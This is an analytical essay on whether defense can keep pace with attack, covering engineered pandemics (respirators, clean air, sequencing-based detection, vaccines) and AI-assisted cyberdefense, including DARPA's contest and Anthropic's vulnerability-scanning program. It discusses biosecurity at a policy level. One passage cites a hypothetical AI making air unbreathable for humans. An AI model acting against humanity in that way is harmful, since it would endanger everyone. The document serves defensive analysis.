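Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work. Which side has the advantage in these attacks seems to depend on how the defenders protect people. If they need a separate vaccine for each possible pathogen, they can never cover every weak point, because someone can always make another pathogen. But pathogens can enter the body by only a limited number of routes, and defenses could in principle block them all, even if nobody knew which pathogen was coming. Unlike an interceptor, a filter also remains in place for the next attack.

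### What tilts the balance

Self-replication tends to favor attack. A virus makes its own copies in the people it infects, so starting an outbreak costs the attacker about the same whether a thousand people fall ill or a billion. But the defenders' costs usually grow with the number of people they protect.

Contagion also gives defenders an opportunity, because an outbreak grows only if each case infects more than one other person on average. Defenders can therefore make it shrink without protecting everyone perfectly. If each case would otherwise infect three people, blocking slightly more than two-thirds of infections is enough.

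Defenders have a harder task when an attacker needs only one breach, as may be the case when stealing a secret or shutting down a control system. If the software in the earlier example had 1,000 flaws instead of ten, and each side found 99 per cent of them, the attacker could still expect to find about ten that the defender had missed. Defenders can improve their position by removing weak points, for instance by running less software, and by dividing a system into separate parts so that one breach doesn't expose the whole.

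Speed matters most against threats that grow exponentially. If cases double every three days, a 30-day delay in responding means about a thousand times as many cases. Defenses that are always on, such as clean indoor air, avoid this delay because they work before anyone detects an outbreak. Surprise usually helps attackers, as Jervis observed about weapons in general.

The cost of protecting each person determines whether defense on this scale is possible. Suppose that $50 of equipment per person would protect the world's 8 billion people against a pathogen that an attacker can make for $1 million. Protecting everyone would cost $400 billion, or 400,000 times what the attacker spends. By the usual definition, attack has an overwhelming advantage. Yet $400 billion is little more than a third of what one year of Bostrom's freedom tags would cost, and if the equipment lasted ten years, it would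 cost $5 per person a year.

The proposal depends more on whether defenders can afford defense than on whether the ratio is favorable. Defenders can tolerate a terrible ratio if they are much richer than the attacker. But if every new pathogen required another $400 billion, even the whole world would eventually run out of money. So anyone who claims that biology favors defense in the long run has to explain how one set of defenses could work against many pathogens.

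### Has the balance been stable?

An optimist might cite Maxwell Tabarrok's essay "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes", which questions whether an AI could defeat humanity by inventing weapons that humans could not defend against. Part of his evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict as a share of world population, which shows no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons.

The balance between attack and defense might plausibly be stable for two reasons. Inventors of a new weapon can expect their rivals to copy it, so they have an incentive to develop a defense as well. Threatened people also adapt. If cheap drones could sink a ten-billion-dollar aircraft carrier, the navy would buy any countermeasure that cost less than the expected losses, and it could justify spending more to protect more valuable targets.

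A reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, argues that deaths in war do not measure the balance, since strong defenses can make wars deadlier by prolonging them, as in the First World War. It also argues that the balance normally describes a particular pair of opponents, so a world total can hide large differences between pairs. Changes in territory may be a better guide, and over the very long run a few powerful states have come to control far more of the world's land. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 per cent of it.

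Another of its objections, that attackers may need an advantage only briefly, matters more for dangerous research. A later shift back toward defense doesn't help a society that has already lost everything. A pathogen could do its damage in one such period if it spread worldwide before anyone had a vaccine.

Attackers also have less incentive to develop defenses if they don't need protection from their own weapon. The reply's example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable for humans. Bostrom's apocalyptic residual would be a human example.

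The reply also points out that the deadliest conflicts have become deadlier. Before 1600, no conflict on the graph killed more than 100 people per 100,000 of the world's population, but several have in each century since. A commenter offered a different explanation, suggesting that earlier wars could be just as destructive locally but happened at different times in different places, whereas the world wars involved much of the planet at once. If so, the averages may look stable while the chance of everyone suffering together has grown, the kind of risk that matters most for recovery.

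History gives some reason to expect that people will adapt to new dangers, but much less reason to expect that they will do so before the first disaster.

### Can anyone measure it?

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as a ratio of costs and argues that critics have exaggerated how hard it is to measure. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) reports that others consider the ratio inherently unmeasurable and prefer more concrete indicators, such as how many attackers die for each defender killed or each piece of territory taken.

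Scholars also disagree about which factors to count. Some count only technology, because it is common to every case. Others add geography, the size of the forces, diplomacy and domestic politics, but critics reply that a theory with so many factors can explain any outcome after the fact. Learning from past wars is also difficult, according to Blagden, because they are not a representative sample. A war happens only when at least one side thinks the conditions are good enough to gamble on violence.

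These doubts probably matter less for some defenses than others. Engineers can measure how many particles a filter removes and what it costs to install. It is much harder to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to get around it, especially if nobody has tried. The communities can still ask a narrower question, such as the cost of keeping an outbreak below a certain size if a strain with given properties escaped.

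Blagden also doubts that states can use the offense-defense balance to judge each other's intentions. Skeptics he discusses argue that an aggressor can pretend to be peaceful and later use defensive equipment to attack. But he thinks the balance affects whether people who already have a motive to attack will do so. This suggests that strong defenses could discourage some attacks on the communities as well as limit the damage, since an attack that is likely to fail is less tempting.

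### The danger of a middling defense

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) argues that the relationship between attackers' advantage and states' welfare is U-shaped, whereas most researchers assume that any shift toward attack makes states worse off. In the paper's model, two states each decide how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. They can't consume or invest what they spend on arms.

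When defense has a very large advantage, a few arms are enough to deter an attack. As the advantage shrinks, each state has to spend more on deterrence, and eventually war breaks out anyway. Wars are worst when neither attack nor defense has much of an advantage, because extra arms then have the most effect on who wins. Both states spend heavily, and the war tends to last a long time. If attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but short, and afterwards the winner rules alone and no longer needs to arm against the other state.

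Bressler and colleagues offer Japan as a historical example. Its warring lords fought for more than a century while territory was hard to conquer and hold. Then new technology and military organization let three successive leaders unify the country, and a long peace followed. They also stress that states are still best off under a large defensive advantage, that leaders have often overestimated how well an attack would go, and that joining together by agreement is better than conquest.

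On the right-hand side of the U, welfare recovers because one state eliminates the other. That offers autonomous communities very little, since it would end the variety that the framework is meant to protect. A pandemic also leaves no victor who could keep the peace.

The middle of the U is more relevant to communities. Those that build moderately good defenses may bear most of the expense and still be unable to drop any restrictions. The ten-flaws example is similar, except that the system is least safe when both sides are moderately skilled, rather than at an intermediate balance between attack and defense. In both cases, early progress toward strong defenses is a poor reason to relax restrictions.

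### Accidents have no attacker

When a virus escapes by accident, there is no attacker's cost to put in the ratio. The communities could instead compare the cost of limiting the damage with the cost of preventing the leak, or with the value of the research that caused it.

Accidents also aren't aimed at weak points, as attacks can be. Suppose that defenses block nine of the ten routes by which a virus might spread from a laboratory, and that all ten are equally likely. An accident gets through one time in ten, but an attacker who knows which route is open gets through every time. Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model therefore overstates the danger of accidents, because its attacker chooses where to mass troops. Their software model fits accidents better, because the attacker's discoveries in it don't depend on what the defender has missed. The calculations for the hundred communities also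 suit accidents better than attacks, because they assume that defenses stop a fixed share of releases.

This advantage over accidents disappears if the researchers were looking for weak points in the defenses. A laboratory might select strains that evade existing vaccines to help design better ones. If such a strain escaped, it would get past the existing vaccines as effectively as a weapon. Natural selection can also produce variants that evade immunity once a virus is spreading.

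Jervis argued that nuclear weapons could make states secure, even though no defense against them worked, because each side feared retaliation. Deterrence offers little protection against accidents such as laboratory leaks, because nobody chooses to cause them, though the threat of punishment might make a laboratory more careful.

His question about telling defensive means from offensive ones also changes when the danger is an accident rather than an attack. Neighbors who fear an attack want to know what a laboratory intends, but an honest laboratory can still leak. For accidents, it makes more sense to ask whether the community could get the same protection without creating the dangerous strain, for example by monitoring wild birds more closely or improving the air in its buildings. If it could, its neighbors have a reasonable objection to the research even if they trust the researchers completely.

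Fear of accidents can lead to deliberate attacks. If a laboratory's neighbors have weak defenses and expect a leak to kill many of them, they have a motive to destroy the laboratory before one occurs. The laboratory's community would then have a reason to arm itself, creating a security dilemma that began without any hostile intent. Better defenses would reduce the neighbors' motive to attack, whatever they thought of the research.

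## Could societies withstand an engineered pandemic?

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the biosecurity program at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), thinks a society could keep going even if someone released a virus designed to kill as many people as possible. He explained his plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. Its "four pillars" are respirators, buildings with clean air, early detection, and medical countermeasures such as vaccines and drugs. The first three are pathogen-agnostic, meaning they work even if no one knows which pathogen is spreading. They would give researchers time to develop the fourth. Snyder-Beattie thinks a concerted effort could provide the first three widely by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion.

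Pathogens that spread only from person to person are easier to defend against, because people can avoid infection by keeping apart. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical laboratory organisms that might persist in soil and dust, would be much harder to keep out.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had already argued for a similar combination in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. He wanted governments to slow the spread of dangerous knowledge and DNA while they built up detection and defenses. Snyder-Beattie calls prevention "Plan A", and his program spends most of its money on it. So neither argues that defenses would justify giving up on prevention, at least for now.

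### Respirators

The airways are the hardest route into the body to block. The lungs have about 10,000 times the surface area of the eyes, and nobody can go without air for long. Water, food and surfaces are easier to sterilize than air, and skin is already a good barrier.

A mask's protection factor measures how well it keeps out particles. A factor of 100 means the wearer breathes in one particle for every hundred in the surrounding air. Snyder-Beattie compares five kinds of equipment.

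| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | below 10 | $0.05–0.10 |
| Disposable N95 | 10–100 | $0.50–1 |
| Elastomeric half-mask respirator | 100–1,000 or more | $20–80 |
| Powered air-purifying respirator | about 10,000 | $600–2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | about 1 million | $2,000–10,000 |

He favors the elastomeric respirator, a reusable mask with replaceable filters. An N95 is cheaper to buy, but one set of elastomeric filters can last six months, and a wearer would go through many N95s in that time.

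The model he showed in the interview costs around $50, and he is reasonably confident he can get the price down to $10, for example by using food-grade instead of medical-grade silicone. His budget depends on a lower price, because it allows less than $500 million for 30 million respirators, or at most about $17 each.

The respirators are for critical workers, who have to leave home to keep power, water, food and hospitals going while everyone else stays in. Estimates of how many the United States would have to protect to prevent its infrastructure from collapsing range from 12 million to 45 million. Esvelt's count in the GCSP paper helps explain the range. Food, water, distribution, energy and law enforcement employ 4.6 per cent of the US population, or about 16 million people. Adding health care and critical manufacturing brings the share to just over 10 per cent, or about 34 million. Including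 the other occupations defined as essential raises it to 16.5 per cent. A stockpile of 30 million would be more than enough for the narrowest list but slightly too small for the 34 million workers on the list Esvelt thinks most accurate.

In tests on wearers, elastomeric respirators consistently reach a protection factor above 100, while properly worn N95s range from just over 10 for the worst fits to over 100 for the best. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that his preferred elastomeric model fits about 90 per cent of faces at the first try. At that rate, 3 million of the 30 million workers would initially have a poor fit. A beard can also spoil the seal, wearers find it harder to talk, and moisture collects inside the mask. Snyder-Beattie had not yet worn one for a full working week, and his team still had to check, among other things, how well it fits after eight or ten hours.

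He gives the shelf life as 20 years, which would make a $10 respirator cost 50 cents a year. The usual recommendation is to store the facepiece for only about five years. Even then the respirator would cost $2 a year, so the uncertainty matters less than it would for an expensive device.

Esvelt set a higher standard. He wanted equipment that would block infection completely even when an untrained person wore it badly, and that was comfortable enough to keep on. In his measles example, a patient gives off 100 infectious units a minute, which linger for 100 minutes, so someone sharing a small room could face up to 10,000 units. By his estimate, a powered respirator in perfect condition would still let in between 1 and 6, so he suggested adding germicidal lights. Equipping 30 million workers with even the cheapest powered respirators would cost $18 billion at today's prices.

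Snyder-Beattie relies instead on both people wearing masks. If each mask cuts the aerosol passing through it 100-fold in either direction, the two together cut it 10,000-fold. He thinks basically nothing could spread through that, because a person can only produce so much aerosol. In a typical workplace, measles can infect at most about one person every four minutes. With both people masked, the same infection would take about four weeks of continuous exposure. With only one masked, it would take less than seven hours, roughly one shift, so a nurse treating unmasked patients might well need Esvelt's equipment.

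### How many people have to wear them?

Protecting critical workers keeps society running, but it doesn't necessarily end the outbreak. The outbreak ends only if each case infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose, for illustration, that each case would infect ten people without masks (a reproduction number of 10), and that every mask filters 99 per cent of particles in each direction.

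Suppose also that everyone wears a mask for the same share of contacts, *m*, and that whether one person is masked has no bearing on whether the other is. On average, each side of a contact then lets through 1 − 0.99*m* of the virus. The outbreak shrinks if

10 × (1 − 0.99*m*)² < 1

This requires *m* to be at least about 69 per cent.

The requirement is higher if a fixed group never wears masks, because its members are both the easiest to infect and the most infectious. An infected member would infect ten people if nobody wore masks, but masks block nearly all infections outside the group. If the group makes up a share *u* of a well-mixed population, each infected member infects about 10*u* others in the group. The outbreak keeps going within the group unless that number is below one, so *u* must be less than a tenth, which means about 90 per cent of people must always wear masks.

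| Reproduction number without masks | Share of contacts masked, if everyone masks independently | Share of people who must always mask, if the rest never do |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43% | 67% |
| 5 | 56% | 80% |
| 10 | 69% | 90% |
| 15 | 75% | 93% |

The middle column is optimistic because people tend to take their masks off together, for instance at meals. If they always did, they would have to wear them for 90 per cent of contacts. Some elastomeric respirators also have a valve that lets breath out unfiltered, so they protect only the wearer. If every mask had such a valve, the 69 per cent would rise to 91 per cent.

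These details matter more for stopping the spread than a better filter, which mainly helps the person wearing it. If masks filtered only 90 per cent in each direction, the required shares would rise from 69 to 76 per cent and from 90 to 91 per cent.

The outcome depends on where the people who refuse masks live. If they were scattered evenly, almost a tenth of the population could refuse without keeping the outbreak going. But if they formed an autonomous community and had four-fifths of their contacts with one another, each case there would infect about eight others, however well the rest of the world protected itself, and almost everyone in the community would catch the disease.

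Neighbors who kept wearing masks could still control the disease among themselves. Cases would keep arriving, but each would infect fewer than one other person on average, so the chains of infection would die out. The shared minimal framework might therefore not have to force masks on a community that refuses them. That would be a gain for people who want few common rules.

The neighbors would still have to stay masked for longer because of the refusal. The right of exit would also become dangerous if residents fled while infected, so the framework would probably need testing or quarantine rules for people who cross a border. The refusing community's children would face the disease without having chosen to.

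### Cleaner air indoors

The second pillar protects people in places where they take their masks off. Against a disease that spreads only between people, isolation provides most of this protection, and Snyder-Beattie regards clean indoor air as a helpful addition, especially in hospitals.

Snyder-Beattie suggests glycol vapor as one method for an emergency. Propylene glycol is the liquid in theatrical fog machines, and the related triethylene glycol is used in natural gas processing. The vapor seems to kill microbes by drying them out and disrupting their membranes, and it works at concentrations too low to see. Studies in the 1940s, some in military barracks, found that it reduced airborne pathogens by a factor of about 10,000. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that this was close to a best case. He expects a reduction of about 30-fold in an ordinary building, where air flowing in and out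 carries the vapor away. He believes the vapor is extremely safe but wants more research on people who breathe it for long periods.

The United States already makes enough triethylene glycol to treat all its industrial floor space and some of its homes. But nobody has worked out how to redirect the supply in an emergency, so using it this way is still theoretical.

Esvelt put more hope in far-UVC, ultraviolet light with wavelengths of roughly 200 to 230 nanometers. It kills viruses and bacteria in the air and on surfaces but cannot get past the outermost layer of human skin and eyes, so lamps could stay on in occupied rooms. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, far-UVC lamps cut the level of airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent.

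That doesn't show how many infections the lamps would prevent, since people also infect each other in places without lamps. A later randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet light in four Australian care homes found less benefit. Residents had about 9 per cent fewer respiratory infections with the equipment running, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Snyder-Beattie leaves far-UVC to a longer-term plan because he doubts that anyone could install it everywhere within two years. Over a longer period, it has the strong advantage of working while people go about their lives. Esvelt calls lamps and ventilation passive defenses for this reason, and he argues in his GCSP paper that they could pay for themselves. Common infectious diseases cost the US economy about $300 billion in 2017, or around $2,000 per worker, so an employer might install good lamps just to reduce sick leave. *Securing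 Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) also lists germicidal light and ventilation among the main defenses, alongside protective equipment that people can trust.

### Detection

People put on masks only when they know they have a reason to. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, partly because severe symptoms usually appear eight to ten years after infection. An airborne virus with a similar delay could reach most of humanity before anyone fell seriously ill.

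Hospitals would miss such a virus because they mostly test people who are already sick. The third pillar is therefore metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of looking for particular pathogens. Esvelt proposed searching the results for any sequence that becomes exponentially more common, since every pandemic must grow exponentially at some stage.

To illustrate how much warning sequencing would give, suppose that cases double every three days and that it detects the virus once 0.1 per cent of the world has caught it. About half the world would have caught it 30 days later. Ten more doublings in that time would be enough to infect everyone, but growth would slow as the virus ran out of people to infect. The table shows how the warning time changes with earlier or later detection.

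| Share infected at detection | People already infected | Days until half the world is infected | Relative amount of sequencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 20 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 30 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 40 | 100 |

Each extra ten days of warning takes about ten times as much sequencing, a weakness that Snyder-Beattie acknowledges. He expects traditional surveillance of patients to work better for containing an ordinary outbreak, with sequencing as the safeguard against a stealthy one. His target is to detect a virus when about 0.1 per cent of the world's population has it. That is 8 million people, and if the virus killed half of them, 4 million would die even if nobody else caught it. Civilization could survive that, but the toll would be far above any limit on deaths that neighboring communities would likely accept.

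The Nucleic Acid Observatory, which Open Philanthropy funds, has been testing the method on wastewater from more than 20 US sewer systems. In a smaller pilot, its staff swab volunteers' noses on the Boston subway. The project found that influenza C, a type doctors rarely test for, was about as common as influenza A in one Missouri city, which shows that untargeted sequencing can find viruses that ordinary testing misses. In October 2025, Snyder-Beattie expected that by the end of that year the project could detect a new pathogen before it had infected about 1 per cent of a population. He called this "not very good". In the illustration, detection at 1 per cent would give 20 days' warning instead of 30.

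The method also does not yet detect all types of pathogen equally well. To find viruses among the huge amount of other DNA in sewage, the team filters out bacteria, so it could miss a new bacterium that resembled a common one. And many cities have no central sewers to sample. Nasal swabs might work better there, but sequencing supplies are still expensive for laboratories in poor countries.

Esvelt and Snyder-Beattie agree that the cost would be small compared with a defense budget. In his GCSP paper, Esvelt estimates that sequencing wastewater at all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network at major airports could cost as little as tens of millions. Snyder-Beattie budgets less than $100 million a year for his initial program.

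Getting anyone to act may be the harder problem. If sequencing found an unfamiliar virus spreading among people who felt fine, a government would have to ask millions of them to stay home because of a pattern in sewage data. A community that distrusted the laboratory might wait for the first deaths, and would then lose the time that early detection had given it.

### Vaccines and drugs

Masks and clean air could hold off a pandemic, but Snyder-Beattie thinks only medical countermeasures would eventually let people return to normal life. Scientists can now design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus, but testing, approval, manufacturing and distribution take far longer. The first Covid vaccines took almost a year.

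The G7 countries have backed a "100 Days Mission" to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of sequencing a new pandemic virus. Modelers at Imperial College London estimated in 2024 that meeting this goal for Covid would have prevented about 8 million more deaths. But 100 days is too long for a faster virus. Esvelt points out that the omicron variant infected a quarter of the United States and perhaps half of Europe within 100 days of first being sequenced in South Africa. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed them, a single infection would become more than 8 billion in 99 days.

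The other pillars therefore only have to slow the virus, not stop it. Suppose that sequencing detects it when 0.1 per cent of the population has been infected, and that a vaccine reaches everyone 100 days later. To keep infections below 10 per cent of the population until then, masks and isolation would have to lengthen the doubling time from 3 days to about 15. Everyone would still have to keep this up for more than three months, and longer if the vaccine was late.

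Vaccines might also fail against an engineered pathogen. Australian researchers who were trying to sterilize mice added a single gene to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and the altered virus killed even vaccinated animals. HIV attacks the immune cells that a vaccine relies on, and four decades of work have not produced a vaccine against it. Soviet weapons scientists bred plague that resisted 16 antibiotics. Esvelt concludes that any stockpile of known medicines is unreliable against an attacker who can find out what is in it. He would still invest in rapid vaccine production everywhere, because it would work against many pathogens.

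### Does biology favor defense?

Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that attackers have a huge advantage on cost alone. After the September 11 attacks, the United States spent well over $1 billion on smallpox vaccine. A researcher later synthesized horsepox, a virus very similar to smallpox, for about $100,000. By this comparison, defenders spend at least 10,000 times as much as attackers. The ratio would be at least 1,000 if acquiring the skills and evading controls on DNA orders made the attack ten times as expensive.

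His claim that biology favors defense in the long run means that defenders can succeed if they are willing to pay. He thinks this is true for pathogens but has mostly not been true for nuclear weapons. He imagines a person in a box, into which an attacker and a defender can each release any substance they like. The attacker would probably win. Then he imagines ten people in ten connected boxes, where the attacker infects the first person. The defender may not be able to save that person but can build a wall to protect the others. A pathogen is too small to carry the energy it would need to get through walls and filters. Heat, ultraviolet light and disinfectants also destroy it easily.

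He extends the argument to medicine with what he calls the "wrench hypothesis". Anything that copies itself must take in materials and process them with delicate molecular machinery. Some other molecule should be able to jam that machinery, much as antibiotics do in bacteria. Attackers can also design molecules that jam human cells, but these poisons don't replicate, so an attacker would have to deliver them to every victim.

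The argument about walls and filters is the stronger of the two because the same filter works against many pathogens, and Esvelt expects attackers who have several viruses to release them in parallel. Under the wrench hypothesis, even if the right molecule exists for every pathogen, someone still has to find it, show that it doesn't poison people, and make enough of it before most people are infected. Five pathogens might require five such efforts at once. Snyder-Beattie calls the hypothesis speculative and doesn't rely on it for his near-term plan.

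In the story of the boxes, the defender knows who is infected and can put up the wall in time. If infected people spent weeks moving from box to box without symptoms, the wall would go up too late. The defender must also be able to keep the boxes supplied. Snyder-Beattie admits that his plan is not robust to a biological attack that follows a nuclear war, and that cyberattacks during a pandemic would make defense much more complicated.

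Esvelt lists pandemic viruses as favoring offense, which seems to contradict this view, but he is describing the defenses that existed when he wrote. He says these viruses spread fast, can be passed on by people without symptoms, and are nearly impossible to block. He contrasts them with gene drives, engineered genes that spread through a wild species over many generations and that a second gene drive can overwrite. The same GCSP paper predicts that early warning and trusted equipment for essential workers could make nations "virtually immune".

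The two of them disagree less about biology than their labels suggest. Their arguments support the conclusion that a prepared society could afford to block most respiratory transmission if it detected the pathogen in time and kept its infrastructure running, but they don't show that an unprepared society has any advantage over an attacker.

### What AI adds

AI could help attackers by giving them expert advice. Snyder-Beattie and his interviewer worry that a few dozen people might eventually be able to do work that once took a Soviet-style program with thousands of staff.

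*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that does not cause disease. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

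So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also progressed further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

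The result is somewhat reassuring about untrained people using the models of mid-2025. It is much weaker evidence about today's models, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. The trial also can't measure how much AI would help the attackers who most worry Esvelt. He has in mind people like Seiichi Endo, a scientist in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose modern equivalent would already have the laboratory skills that the trial's participants lacked.

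AI might also help an attacker disguise a virus by finding a very different genetic sequence that does the same thing. Companies that screen DNA orders and people who monitor sewage might not recognize it. Snyder-Beattie answers that checking a design should be easier than creating one, so the same tools ought to help defenders more. That seems right for a single design, but defenders have to check every order and every sample, and an attacker needs only one design that passes. Esvelt's approach to detection partly avoids this problem because it looks for any sequence that becomes more common every few days, even one that nobody recognizes.

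Defenders might benefit most from drug development. Snyder-Beattie imagines software that takes a new pathogen's sequence, predicts the shape of its proteins, and designs a library of molecules to block them, leaving out any that are toxic or slow to manufacture. He doesn't expect this within the two and a half years of his plan. Even with good designs, people would have to make and test the drugs. The gap that Hong and colleagues found between benchmark scores and laboratory results is a reason for caution about AI-designed cures as well as AI-assisted attacks.

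### What exists so far

The defenses in use or in development are well short of the plan's targets.

| Target for the end of 2027 | Progress by 2025–26 |
|---|---|
| Respirators for 30 million critical US workers, available within 24 hours | US agencies bought about 2.7 million in 2023 and 2024. A nonprofit, ProEquip, is working on a stockpile for essential workers |
| A tested guide that lets ordinary people cut airborne pathogens in a building at least 1,000-fold within two weeks | Informal tests with tape and towels achieved about a 30-fold cut in the particles that are hardest to filter. No validated guide existed in 2026 |
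| Detection of any new pathogen at about 0.1 per cent infected | The pilot network expected to reach about 1 per cent by the end of 2025 |

The plan sets no comparable date for new medical countermeasures. The 2.7 million respirators are 9 per cent of the target and would cover between 6 and 23 per cent of critical US workers, depending on which estimate of their number is right. Some employers have their own respirators, but nobody seems to have a current count. Open Philanthropy has given hundreds of millions of dollars to biosecurity, mostly for prevention. Only about 160 people worldwide work full time on reducing the risk that engineered pathogens pose to human survival, according to one 2026 estimate.

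Small communities could buy their own respirators without waiting for a large state to act. If respirators cost $10 each, a community of 50,000 could buy one for every resident for $500,000. Even at today's price of about $50, it would pay $2.5 million. Equipping a billion essential workers worldwide at the lower price would cost $10 billion, or $500 million a year if the respirators lasted 20 years.

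However, a community could not fully protect itself alone. According to Snyder-Beattie, some Covid vaccines needed more than 200 components from many countries. If only a few communities had respirators, their residents might survive the first months, but the factories they needed for a vaccine might close because the workers there had no respirators.

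## Can AI-assisted cyberdefense keep pace with attack?

Vaccine factories, disease monitoring and power grids all run on software, so a cyberattack during a pandemic could disable the defenses communities rely on. Research on software can also harm people who had no say in it. In 2017, a hacking tool leaked from the US National Security Agency, and attackers used it to build WannaCry, a program that spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts.

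Microsoft had released a fix about two months before the attack, but many organizations had not installed it. Somebody has to find a flaw, confirm that it is real, and write, test and ship a fix, and then users have to install it. AI has made finding flaws much faster but has helped less with the later steps, and attackers can keep using a flaw until users install the fix.

### Finding flaws

From 2023 to 2025, the US military research agency DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to test how well AI could find and fix software flaws. According to *SoK* (2026), an analysis of the contest, each team had to build a system that used language models to do this in real C and Java projects without human help. The organizers planted 63 flaws for the final, so, unlike with ordinary software, they knew how many there were to find.

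DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven finalists' systems searched 54 million lines of code and together found 54 of the planted flaws, or 86 per cent, up from 37 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. These totals combine seven systems, so a defender running only one would probably have found fewer.

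Newer models have searched far more software. Anthropic (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and other partners through Project Glasswing, rather than releasing it to the public. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as an older Anthropic model had helped it find two versions earlier.

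Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these were serious. The figures are rough because they come from only 33 reports and, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes, organizations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic thinks the true number is at least five times higher.

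### Confirming them

Scanners may report flaws that don't exist or hardly matter. By May, Mythos Preview had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of them. They judged 91 per cent of those to be real and 62 per cent to be as serious as the model had estimated. That is a good record for a scanner, but people had checked less than a third of the list.

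Maintainers, the developers who look after a project, have had less encouraging results. In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects free scans through OSS Scanner. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticizes the service for shifting the work of checking onto maintainers. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports, rejecting 19 and rating the other 6 low severity.

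Curl is only one project, and it may be an unusually hard test. Suppose a scanner raises 20 false alarms in every project. If it also finds 180 real flaws, 90 per cent of its reports are correct. If it finds only 10 because the project has already been well inspected, a third are correct. So checking reports may become more tedious as software becomes safer, unless scanners also raise fewer false alarms.

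### Writing and testing a fix

The systems in DARPA's AIxCC contest patched 43 of the 63 planted flaws, or 68 per cent, up from 25 per cent in the semifinal. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152. They did less well on real flaws. The *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists patches for 11 of the 12 found in Java software but for none of the 6 found in C. Six flaws is a small sample, but defenders most need help with C, which is used in many operating systems.

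After the contest, DARPA paid the finalists to work on important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds in open-source projects take two weeks to patch on average, almost 450 times as long as the contest systems needed. The comparison is unfair because the two weeks include the time a report spends waiting for a busy volunteer, but it suggests that writing the code is now a small part of fixing a flaw. Someone still has to understand the report, decide how the program should behave, and check that the patch doesn't break anything users depend on.

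Machines can rerun a project's existing tests within minutes, but those tests cover only the failures somebody thought of. Testing is even harder for software that controls a pump or a turbine, because operators can't easily stop the equipment to try a patch.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (June 2026) describes Patch the Planet, a program that pays security researchers to check flaws and patches before they reach maintainers. Its first sprint found hundreds of issues in five days and added dozens of patches to the projects' code.

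### Shipping and installing it

Many essential open-source projects depend on very few people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that, in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers had written over 90 per cent of the code added in a year. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches.

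By May 22, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75, or 14 per cent. It noted that maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and that its count missed some fixes that projects had not announced. It also acknowledged that its reports were adding to an overloaded system.

The 90 days ended in August, and the recorded number of fixes remained low. VulnCheck, a security company, has tracked the public ledger where Anthropic records its open-source findings. The ledger listed 202 fixes on September 8. Even if all of them were for those 530 flaws, more than 60 per cent of the flaws would have had no recorded fix. By November 2, Anthropic had since added nearly 12,000 findings to the ledger but only 15 fixes.

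VulnCheck's reading is harsh, and the ledger is a poor measure of the whole effort. Many of its entries are unchecked candidates. VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly cataloged flaws to Anthropic, about twice the ledger's 217 fixes, so the ledger probably misses some repairs.

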